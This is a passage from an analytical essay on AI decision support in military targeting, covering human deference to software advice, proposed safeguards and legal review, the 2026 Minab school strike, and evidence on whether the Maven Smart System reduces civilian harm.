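Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law at the University of Aberdeen, makes a legal version of the argument in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*. The title refers to Anthropic's refusal, in February 2026, to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. Villar thinks this red line relies too heavily on the mere presence of a person. A system that produces target profiles selects the features it has classed as relevant and leaves out most of the context needed for a legal assessment. The operator who receives the profile can authorise an attack but lacks the context to judge it. Villar makes an exception for tools that only display information, because their users can still draw their own conclusions.

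The argument is strong when an officer sees only the profile, but it doesn't follow that profiles in themselves prevent judgement. An analyst who also has the underlying images and an afternoon to look for other explanations may end up knowing more about the site than one who started with a month of raw video. Tools that only display information also select it, because a person or a program chooses which twenty minutes of the video to show.

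AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, who has led safety audits. She sees little reason to think that people who double-check an AI's work can catch every mistake. She is surely right, but no safeguard catches every mistake. If a system wrongly recommends 100 attacks, a reviewer who stops 90 is a very good safeguard, and one who stops five is almost useless. The two reviewers look the same on paper, because a person has signed off on every attack that goes ahead.

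The usual reply is that training, experience and design determine what kind of reviewer an army gets. The West Point results support this, though they can't separate the effect of training from the effect of selection. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little background in AI defer more than people with none, so a short course could make an officer more deferential. Training also has little effect on an officer ordered to follow the software. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants would cause errors even if no individual were biased.

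A human who only approves a machine's recommendations can be a safeguard, but it is fair to presume otherwise about any particular force until it has measured how many errors its reviewers catch. Airport security services measure this by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans and recording how often screeners notice them. An army could do the same in exercises, using files that it knows to be wrong.

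### Giving people the means to disagree

Zhou and Greipl proposed a list of safeguards in their 2024 article for the ICRC's blog but did not test them, so most of the evidence has to come from the experiments.

Of the suggested safeguards, letting users cross-check an output against data from another source has the best support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage users to engage critically with an algorithm's outputs and verify them independently. Horowitz and Kahn found that people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft. The other source has to be independent of the software, and people have to take it seriously. The crew of the Vincennes had a correct identification in front of them but preferred their own.

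The evidence that protected time helps is indirect. The harder rounds in the aircraft task allowed 7 seconds instead of 10, but they also hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time. Holbrook's participants could study the target image for as long as they liked before answering, and most still deferred when the robot disagreed. Extra time probably helps only if the operator also has information to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urges Congress to use the annual defence bill to require that a human operator approve each target, "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment".

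A rule setting a minimum review time for each target would also limit how far an army could cut staff. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System with twenty people, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. If each target needed half an hour of one person's attention, twenty people working twelve-hour shifts could review at most 480 targets a day, even if they did nothing else.

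Zhou and Greipl also want outputs that users can understand and question. But Kahn and colleagues note that explanations can make misplaced trust more likely when they are simplistic or hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. A fluent paragraph from a language model about lorries arriving at night might persuade an officer without giving any new reason to believe the rockets are there. The software would be more useful if it listed what would count against its conclusion, such as apple crates at the loading door, and showed whether anyone had looked for them.

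Designers could also have officers record their own view before they see the machine's advice. Participants in both experiments did this, and many still abandoned correct answers, so the measure is not enough by itself. It may still be better than the usual practice of showing the score first, but neither experiment compared the two.

### Limiting what the software may do

Another safeguard is to confine a system to defined tasks and settings. An army might allow a model to pick out tanks in open country but not to classify buildings in a town, where it may be less accurate. The cadets' behaviour gives some reason to think people respond to information about limits. They switched their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described an adviser as extensively tested, though the description made almost no difference to comparable members of the public. In wartime, a commander with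 only one working tool will be tempted to ignore such limits and use it in the next town.

Zhou and Greipl urge particular caution with software that recommends courses of action or predicts what people will do, such as how much of a threat someone poses. Deference is especially dangerous here because an officer has little to check. The cadets could compare a tail with a drawing, but nobody can tell from a photograph what a man will do next week. If an attack kills him, nobody will find out whether the prediction was right, so its errors never appear in the system's record. No experiment described here tested deference to predictions about people. Holbrook's task may come closest, since participants never learned whether they had been right, and their deference was very high.

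They also suggest restricting systems that go on learning in use, because these are especially unpredictable. Deference makes this problem worse. If officers approve nearly everything and the software counts each approval as confirmation, it will assign higher confidence to its own mistakes. But a model that is banned from learning will become outdated as the enemy adapts. Engineers could instead collect new data, retrain the model away from the front and test it before release, though the army would have to use the older version in the meantime.

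### Legal review

A ban on learning in the field would also make legal review more useful, because a lawyer's approval is of little use if the software changes afterwards. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

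It is debatable whether Article 36 covers headquarters software that recommends targets but does not fire weapons. Zhou and Greipl argue that a review must include decision support tools that are built into a weapon system or are part of how armed forces are expected to use one. They ask for reviews of other tools that contribute to decisions on the use of force, at least as a matter of policy. Such reviews would cover the program that flagged the cold store, which might otherwise go unreviewed even though lawyers had approved the bomb.

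They want reviewers to consider how users behave and how much pressure they are under, as well as the technology. Such a review would need trials with real officers, working at wartime speed on files that contain known errors. A review that looked only at the software's accuracy could do harm, because officers may trust the software more once it has a certificate of legal review. In the West Point experiment, some cadets trusted an adviser more because it was described as "extensively tested", although its advice was no more likely to be right than the other advice. The researchers had assigned right and wrong answers at random.

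### Exclusion from nuclear command

Zhou and Greipl want no AI decision support in nuclear command and control. This is stricter than the General Assembly's demand for human control and oversight, which would allow AI as long as people supervised it. The argument is that even a very low rate of misplaced trust is too high if one error could start a nuclear war, and that nobody can measure that rate from experience.

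Supporters of human judgement often cite the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. In September 1983 an early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would hardly consist of only five missiles. One case can't establish how another officer would have acted. The system was an ordinary computer program that analysed satellite data, so a ban on AI in nuclear command would have to specify whether it covers early-warning software. Such software can mislead the people who decide whether to launch a missile, even if it has no part in the launch itself.

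## The Minab school strike and the duty to verify

On 28 February 2026, an attack on a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, killed more than 150 people. The building was on the American target list, but the military had left it about ten years earlier. Asking whether it still belonged to a naval base, a question as simple as Petrov's reason for doubting his computer, might have saved those lives. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls the attack the deadliest reported strike of the US-Israeli war against Iran.

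The law is clear that a working primary school is not a military objective, so the attackers only had to find out what the building was.

### The strike and the death toll

That day was a Saturday, the start of the Iranian school week. American and Israeli air strikes began across Iran at 9.45 in the morning, local time, according to US officials cited by Amnesty International. The provincial governor said the Shajareh Tayyebeh school came under attack at 10.45. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March, reports that three missiles hit the compound in rapid succession while between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports two missiles.

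The school stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Boothby (2026) notes in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that the school had once been part of the compound.

Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156, listing 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, although these categories add up to 155. It also cites independent investigators who counted 157 dead, including 123 children, fifteen of them six years old. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported early on that Iranian health officials put the toll at more than 165, with nearly 100 wounded, and Boothby gives 168. The lower figures are probably closer to the true number, because they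 come with a breakdown of the victims, while the higher ones date mostly from the first weeks. Outsiders have had trouble checking any of these figures. Amnesty could not speak directly to witnesses or families because the Iranian authorities had shut down the internet.

President Trump first blamed Iran, and later suggested that Iran had Tomahawk cruise missiles, the type that hit the school. *UN Report: Reasonable Grounds to Believe US Committed War Crimes in Iran* (Anzalone, 2026), published on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, points out that Iran is not known to have any. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which oversees American operations in the Middle East, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The United States had still not officially acknowledged responsibility in September, according to *U.S. Expands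 AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026).

### Four accounts of the cause

In March, press accounts blamed old intelligence and human error, not AI. *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, published by the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, drew on preliminary investigations to conclude that a precision weapon had hit the school directly, and that the children were not killed incidentally in an attack on the base next door. Planners who believed the building was military had no reason to weigh pupils' lives against its military value, so even a careful proportionality assessment would have started from the wrong facts.

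According to reports in June, an analyst had made a note about the site in 2019, but in a tool not linked to the targeting database. If the note recorded that the building was now a school, the American military had known this for more than six years, but the people choosing targets couldn't see it.

CNN's reporting in July was more damaging. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays CNN's finding that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. Press TV is an Iranian state outlet with an obvious interest in the story, though the reporting is CNN's. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays another CNN report from the same month that investigators had begun work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike,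 but that the Pentagon had delayed the review of the intelligence and released no results.

AI became central to the story in September, when Bloomberg spoke to officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to Erfan's summary, they named old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. Bloomberg also reported that the Maven Smart System had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan's headline goes too far in saying that the Pentagon blames AI. Overreliance on AI was one of four causes, and it was named by people who worked on an unpublished review, not by the Pentagon itself.

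The four accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, identifies the basic problem as an intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. Software that searched such records for naval bases could easily have recommended the school. Staff who then accepted the recommendation without checking it would have made a human error, as the March accounts held, and would also have trusted the software too much. The accounts do conflict over whether the software made any difference, since an officer using the same record without it might have picked the same building.

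Nobody now seriously disputes that an American missile hit a working school or that the intelligence was out of date, but people still disagree about how much Maven mattered. Several facts that would settle this are missing, including who approved the strike, how long anyone spent on the file, what Maven displayed, whether the school's own entry carried a warning, and whether the school was on a no-strike list. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is very likely right, but he was giving an opinion while the inquiry was still unpublished.

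### Which checks were feasible

Article 57 requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is a military objective. Britain's 1998 declaration defines "feasible" as practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Under that definition, an attacker who makes an honest mistake has broken no rule if they made the checks that were practicable. The United States also accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

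The school had stood in the same place for years, and the attackers could photograph it from space. Other targets are very hard to check, such as a rocket launcher under a tarpaulin that may be there for only ten minutes, protected by air defences that no drone can survive. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) quotes an analysis by Joseph Orenstein that describes the school's civilian character as "visible, documented, and verifiable". Without a source in Minab or any risk to a pilot's life, the attackers could have compared a recent satellite image with the record, searched for the building on public maps, or asked whether any other part of the American government held information on it.

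Orenstein goes further and argues that failing to keep the intelligence current before approving a strike on such a site itself breaches Article 57. This is convincing for a fixed building that the attacker can easily observe. A record from ten years ago can't show whether a building is a military objective today. The same problem arises under the Pentagon's presumption that an object is protected unless information indicates otherwise, because an old database entry indicates a naval base only if the reader ignores its date.

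The natural defence is that this criticism relies on hindsight. Planners had a long list of targets, and most of the entries were presumably right. Nobody knew this one was wrong, and rechecking every entry takes effort that an army could use elsewhere.

Some invented figures show how much work verification might take. Suppose a force plans to strike 1,000 fixed sites on the first day of a war, and an analyst needs 20 minutes to compare each record with a recent image. Checking the whole list would take about 333 hours, which ten analysts could finish in a working week. If two of the thousand entries were wrong, the force would have spent about 167 hours on each mistake it found, which is very little work to avoid bombing a school. The force could also start with the oldest records. If only 200 entries were more than five years old, checking those would take about 67 hours.

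So the defence from hindsight fails unless something prevented the planners from spending that week. Human Rights Watch, which verified 14 videos and photographs of the aftermath, similarly wanted investigators to establish whether the attackers should have known that the school was there and that children would be in class that morning.

### Whether a self-chosen pace excuses a missed check

Armed forces have good reasons to want a high operational tempo, the rate at which they carry out operations. If an attacker hits a few bases a day, the enemy can move its missiles and commanders out of the rest. A simultaneous attack on hundreds of sites may even shorten the war. The definition of feasibility includes military considerations, so a commander can legitimately count the loss of surprise as a reason not to delay.

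However, this is a reason only for firing the missiles at the same time. The United States and Israel chose the day the war began, so whatever time pressure their staffs felt on the morning of 28 February, they could have verified a fixed building in the weeks before. Using satellite photographs to do this would not have warned anyone of the attack. Human Rights Watch's general point, that a force can't choose a fast method and then use lack of time as an excuse, therefore applies fully to Minab.

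Even if the planners really had run out of time, they could have left the unchecked entries off the first day's list. Any real naval building among them would then have survived until somebody checked it, and whether that military disadvantage was acceptable depends on the building. Postponing a strike on a command bunker might be dangerous, but it is hard to see why a strike on one more building at a provincial base could not wait a day.

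The hour at which the attack began also matters. An attacker who opens a war with hundreds of strikes based on old records should expect a few to hit the wrong building. Hitting a school by mistake at 10.45 on a school day kills dozens of children. At three in the morning, the same mistake would probably have destroyed empty classrooms, though a mistaken strike on an apartment block would have been worse at night. There may have been strong military reasons for attacking in the morning, and the law doesn't forbid it. But that choice made it more important to thoroughly check buildings that people use by day.

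Boothby asks why Iran would place a school next to a military facility. Article 58 of the Protocol requires defenders to keep civilians away from military objectives as far as feasible, and Iran may have neglected this duty. If a missile aimed at the base had gone astray, or its blast had reached the classrooms, that neglect would be an important part of the explanation. But the missiles at Minab hit the building the Americans had aimed at, and a defender's breach does not release an attacker from the duty to verify.

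### The cuts to civilian harm staff

The Pentagon had also cut staff whose job was to prevent such mistakes. A plan adopted in 2022 had placed specialists in civilian harm at American commands and created a centre to support them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later moved to dismantle the programme. In March Lawfare urged investigators to consider whether those moves had helped make the attack possible, and by September officials involved in the review were naming staffing cuts among the causes.

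Their testimony makes a link plausible but doesn't prove one. Civilian harm staff help to keep no-strike lists current, and that work failed at Minab. But the building stopped being a military site about ten years before the strike, so the error must have survived several years when those specialists were in post, as well as many years before that. A better-staffed office would have had another chance to find the error, particularly if planners had sent the office the list before the war.

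The cuts also complicate the legal argument, because a check that is easy for fifty people may be impossible for five. If feasibility depended only on the staff available that week, a government could reduce its legal duties by dismissing its analysts. But the law can't demand a fixed number of analysts, since it also binds poor states and armed groups that have none. A shortage of staff should therefore reduce the number of attacks a force may launch, not the care it owes before each one. An army that can properly verify only 300 targets before the opening day should start with those 300 and add others as its staff clear them.

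### What the UN mission found

On 17 September 2026, the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on the Islamic Republic of Iran, which the United Nations Human Rights Council set up in 2022, published its findings on the strike. Much of its report, A/HRC/63/61, covers Iran's abuses against its own people. The report also examines two American strikes of 28 February, one on the Minab school and the other on a sports centre in Lamerd, where at least 22 people died.

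The mission sees reasonable grounds to think that American forces committed the crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack" at Minab, in this case one that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian property. This finding is in paragraph 126 of its report, which Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) reproduces. In the mission's view, the Americans meant to hit that building but were reckless about what it was. News accounts left some confusion about this. Anzalone opens by reporting that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building", which sounds like a deliberate attack on children. However, the passages Anzalone quotes further down confirm that the finding concerns recklessness, since they describe the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence" and equate acting wilfully with recklessness.

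Accounts of the mission's finding on the Lamerd strike also conflict. Anzalone reports that the mission called that strike indiscriminate too, while Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, reports that it found the strike disproportionate because the weapon chosen scatters fragments over a wide area. The United States denies carrying out the strike.

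Headlines also differed on how certain the mission was. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) sounds like a verdict, while the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* is closer to the text. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a standard for opening a case, well short of the proof a criminal court would need. The mission had written to Washington three times without a reply, and it had no access to the Pentagon's inquiry. It cited civil society organisations, which considered failures of verification the most likely cause of the strike.

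Two specialists found the mission's legal reasoning weak. A post on Opinio Juris calls it unconvincing, but expresses no doubt that American forces committed war crimes in the war. Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make its case.

The word "indiscriminate" is one difficulty, because it usually suggests an attacker who fires into a town without caring what the shells hit, whereas these missiles hit the building that the planners had chosen. The mission can answer that under Article 51 an attack is indiscriminate if it is "not directed at a specific military objective", and the school was not one. But on that reading every mistaken strike on a civilian building is indiscriminate, however carefully the attacker checked, and only recklessness would then separate crimes from accidents.

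Recklessness generally means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead regardless, so the mission's finding depends heavily on which account of the cause is true. If commanders saw a warning that the school's record was old and bypassed it, they knew of the risk, and the mission is probably right. If the only clue was a note from 2019 in a tool they never opened, their failure looks more like negligence. Negligence could still breach the duty to verify without making anyone a war criminal, and the United States would be responsible for that breach as a state. Overreliance on Maven could be either reckless or negligent, depending on whether the staff knew how old its data were.

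### What human judgement would have changed

If Petraeus is right, a human made the decision to strike, and more than 150 people still died. Supporters of machine targeting could cite Minab as proof that human approval achieves little. Opponents could reply that approval isn't the same as judgement, and that a person who had really assessed the evidence would have stopped the attack.

The reply is right about what evidence existed, but too optimistic about what was in the file. Almost any officer would have refused to bomb the building after seeing children in the yard. But if the file contained an old photograph, an accurate grid reference and the words "naval compound", an officer could have studied it for an hour in good faith and still approved the strike. More thought would have helped only if it led the officer to ask how old the information was or to order a new photograph.

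Each account of the cause also implies a different remedy. If staff accepted Maven's recommendation because it came from Maven, a sceptical analyst might well have saved the school, and the experiments on deference to machine advice are directly relevant. The 2019 note points to a different cause, because an analyst had apparently done the human part well and the link between two computer systems failed. Fairly routine software engineering would have brought that note to someone's attention, whereas more judgement at the moment of approval would not have.

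CNN's account is the most awkward for anyone who treats human judgement as the safeguard, because in it the database produced the right warning and people overrode it. Had the commanders heeded it, the children might have lived. The commanders may not have exercised judgement in the full sense, since they may have dismissed hundreds of warnings at once to keep to a timetable. But human judgement requires the power to decide otherwise, and that includes the power to ignore good advice.

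Human judgement would therefore have mattered most well before the strike, in decisions about how old a record may be, who must clear a warning, and how many targets the staff could properly verify by the opening day.

### Central Command's changes

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. Although this answers a case of overreliance on AI with more AI, software could do well at the tedious work of checking thousands of records against new images. A model could compare each site's description with last week's photograph and flag a new wall, a separate gate or a painted playground. It could check the whole database every night, which no team of analysts could do.

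A check of a target record is useful only if it draws on newer evidence from outside that record, such as a recent image or a current list of schools. A language model that checked the old entry only for internal consistency would have reported the school as a verified target.

Warnings must also lead to action, and false alarms make that difficult. In a hypothetical database of 10,000 entries, 20 have become civilian buildings. A model that catches 18 of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other entries will produce 517 warnings, of which 499 are false. Checking them at 20 minutes each would take about 172 hours, against more than 3,300 for the whole database. Yet staff would find nothing wrong in about 96 of every 100 warnings, and in a hurry they would be tempted to bypass them, as commanders reportedly did before Minab. Central Command could reduce that temptation by blocking a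 flagged target until a named officer has looked at a new image and recorded what it shows. The block would not cover the two civilian buildings the model missed, and officers may be less inclined to check those than before, because the software did not flag them.

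## Whether decision support reduces civilian harm

Software might save civilians' lives by checking old target records against new photographs, among other uses. Supporters of decision support claim more broadly that people kill fewer civilians when they decide with its help. Critics answer that it also lets armed forces attack far more often. Both may be right, because supporters usually mean deaths per strike, while critics usually mean deaths over a whole war.

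### The argument from lives saved

People in combat often make lethal decisions while exhausted and afraid. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls commanding an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were approaching. Ramos authorised fire at the wrong place, and two Rangers were hit. Ramos wants people to keep the decision to kill, but thinks that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Since every report agreed, the software would have needed other evidence, such as the positions of friendly troops, to find a contradiction.

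An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organisation, and nine members of his family, including seven children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the airport during the evacuation. The military followed the car Ahmadi was driving for hours, believing that he was preparing another attack. The Air Force's inspector general found that confirmation bias had contributed to the mistake, and that video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch.

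The strike took place without help from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by applying computer vision to drone video and later produced the Maven Smart System. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the programme, reports that one member of the Maven team blamed the deaths on Google. The company had let its Maven contract lapse after employees protested, and the team member believed the family would have lived if this had not delayed the software.

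The moral argument for decision support is that if an officer would kill fewer civilians with the software than without it, a force that refuses it lets people die whom it could have spared. There is also a legal argument. Article 57 requires attackers to take feasible precautions, so a force that has a reliable tool for spotting civilians might breach that duty by not using it.

The case for decision support depends on whether an officer using it would kill fewer civilians. One Google engineer who opposed the Maven contract complained to Manson that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus replies that software can quickly spot civilians and warning signs that people miss. In Kabul, a program might well have marked the child, though someone would still have had to react within two minutes. It would have helped less with the crew's main error, which was misjudging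 who was driving the Toyota and why. A program that recognises vehicles would have marked the Toyota as a vehicle, which the crew already knew.

### Software that looks for civilians

Wavell Room's *Algorithms of war*, an article by the ICRC advisers Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds, mentions tools that would alert forces to the presence of civilians or recognise emblems such as the red cross and red crescent. Some such tools already exist. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven's map outlines possible targets in yellow, and schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. Software that forecasts the effects of a strike can suggest a smaller bomb, or a time when fewer people are nearby, that a hurried officer would not have considered. The software can also record what the officer saw and who approved the strike.

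Mistakes in tools that warn of civilians tend to do less harm than mistakes in tools that look for fighters. If software wrongly reports a child in a yard, the attack waits while someone checks, whereas a false report of a fighter may get someone killed. Deferring to software is therefore much safer when it warns of civilians than when it nominates a target.

However, officers may take the absence of a warning as proof that nobody is there, as with unflagged entries in a target database. A tool that spots nine in ten people outdoors and nobody indoors would show a village as empty at three in the morning, when everyone is in bed. A tool that identifies clinics by their emblems could also miss one whose emblem is missing or covered in dust.

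Supporters add that software saves time on routine work, giving commanders more time to watch and wait before they attack. Stewart and Hinds think this oversimplifies how forces plan. Analysts study a neighbourhood's "pattern of life", meaning who comes and goes and when, and observing a week of activity takes a week. The commander responsible for the Kabul strike said that the military had lacked time for this work, and old footage would not have helped, because the Taliban takeover had changed how people in the city behaved. Software can't shorten the observation period, but it can process more of the footage. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* notes that during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the video.

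### Harm per strike and total harm

Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes a month, which kill 40 civilians, or 0.4 per strike. It then adopts software that halves deaths per strike to 0.2, but the number of strikes triples to 300. The strikes now kill 60 civilians a month, 20 more than before. Halving deaths per strike reduces total deaths only if the number of strikes less than doubles.

Supporters could reply that a force which attacks faster may win sooner. If a slower campaign killed 40 civilians a month, it would kill 480 in a year. A faster campaign that killed 60 a month would kill fewer in total only if it ended the war in less than eight months. Some of the extra strikes might also replace more harmful attacks, such as shelling a town.

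Civilian deaths per strike can fall even if nobody becomes safer. Suppose a military carries out 100 strikes that kill 40 civilians. With a decision support system, it would carry out 100 similar strikes that also kill 40 civilians, plus 200 strikes on depots in empty desert that kill no one. Deaths per strike would drop from 0.4 to about 0.13. A fair test therefore has to compare strikes on similar targets and also count how many strikes there were.

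### Somalia before and after Maven

American forces have attacked al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group in Somalia, for well over a decade, and Airwars has records of alleged American strikes there since 2007. According to Manson, Maven reached the American special forces at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation, looks at civilian harm before and after that date. Airwars produced it with The Intercept, which published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

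| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Both total harm and harm per strike rose. If each strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 are therefore due to the greater number of strikes and about 19 to the greater harm per strike. The rise in harm per strike is less certain than the rise in total harm, because the last row corresponds to roughly 9 strikes before Maven and a little over 30 after it, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

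The comparison can't show that Maven caused either rise. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target of a strike there was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Looser rules would probably have raised both total deaths and deaths per strike even without Maven.

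Kraus reports that the special operators in Somalia found Maven useless and disconnected it. They only later found, with a contractor's help, that it could sometimes be useful. So Maven can't have influenced any strike during part of the two years after December 2017.

Policy also appears to have driven the number of strikes in later years. Common Dreams quotes a count of 48 air strikes in Somalia during Barack Obama's eight years as president, 63 in 2019 alone, and 51 in Joe Biden's four years. Strikes in Somalia became much less frequent under Biden, even though Maven spread through the American armed forces during his presidency.

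The looser rules could equally have masked a reduction in harm from Maven. If the rules alone would have doubled deaths per strike from 0.39 to 0.78, and Maven then cut that by a third, the result would be 0.52, the figure in the Airwars data. Shabibi is right that the data contain no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but this method could not have detected such a reduction. The Intercept accepts that other factors contributed and that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

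The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars relies largely on local reports, which it grades by the quality of their sources. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only reports that it graded as fair or that American forces confirmed. The two minimums in the study add up to 104, more than Airwars' minimum of 91, so the study probably included some weaker reports. For 2019 alone, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism gave 0 to 29 civilian deaths. The official figures are no more reliable, since American forces accept only five civilian deaths in the whole campaign, and in early 2020 they accepted only two, as The Intercept (2020) reported.

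### How accurately Maven recognises objects

According to Manson's book, Maven's first models were less than 30 per cent accurate in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. In Somalia, more than half of the detections were wrong. The software had improved by 2024, but in test results that Bloomberg published, it identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

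A machine that is less accurate than people can still help them by narrowing their search. *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports Colonel Joe O'Callaghan's description of a test by the same corps, apparently in 2021. The AI alone achieved 44 per cent precision, the share of identifications that were right. People alone achieved about 85 per cent, and people who used the AI to decide where to look achieved more than 95 per cent. Those using the AI also finished in about an hour instead of more than five, because they no longer had to search 700 square kilometres of imagery.

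This is the best published evidence for decision support, since it compares people using the software with people working without it. But the result also shows how a lower error rate can still lead to more errors overall. In the time the unaided analysts needed for 100 identifications, about 15 of them wrong, the aided analysts could make 500, up to 25 of them wrong. The total falls only if the force spends some of the time it saves on checking or leaves it unused. O'Callaghan welcomed the software partly because it allowed "more targeting". The test also didn't measure what the analysts missed. If they looked only at what the AI marked, they may have overlooked anything it failed to detect.

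An accurate detection can also lead to a civilian's death. In 2019, as American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim that they were civilians harmed by the strike, and it never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the software detected the vehicle correctly but gave the commander no information about who was inside.

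All these figures are old, and more recent ones mostly measure speed. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, relays Manson's reporting that computer vision took American forces from under a hundred targets a day to a thousand, and that large language models raised this to 5,000. Planning software has also improved quickly. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in a 2025 Air Force experiment, AI tools produced ten plans of attack in about eight seconds while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three, but that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. In the next experiment, 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of those made by people, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. The base's announcement mentions risk, fuel, timing and routes, but gives no figure for expected civilian deaths.

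Newer accuracy figures probably exist. MeriTalk reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has been responsible for Maven's vision models, has formal criteria for evaluating its AI and a standard information card for its models.

### Maven in the war with Iran

CSIS, an American policy institute, writes that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, ten times what had been possible before. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Commanders could use the system to rank targets by strategic importance, choose weapons and produce a new list within minutes of each strike. The Minab school was on the target list, though the White House maintained that every target was a legitimate military one.

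If the number of strikes per day rises tenfold, civilian deaths per strike must fall by more than 90 per cent for fewer civilians to die each day. CSIS's broadly favourable account reports no such fall. It argues that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour because people can validate the AI's labels, but this does not show that they do. In Manson's book, one officer used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession.

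Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), he adds that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. The outcome so far gives little reason to hope that faster bombing will spare civilians by ending a war early, though a slower campaign might have gone no better.

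The Iran campaign is a poor test of whether Maven makes individual strikes safer for civilians. Brian Hudson, in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes. There are therefore hardly any strikes without Maven for comparison.

### What data would settle the question

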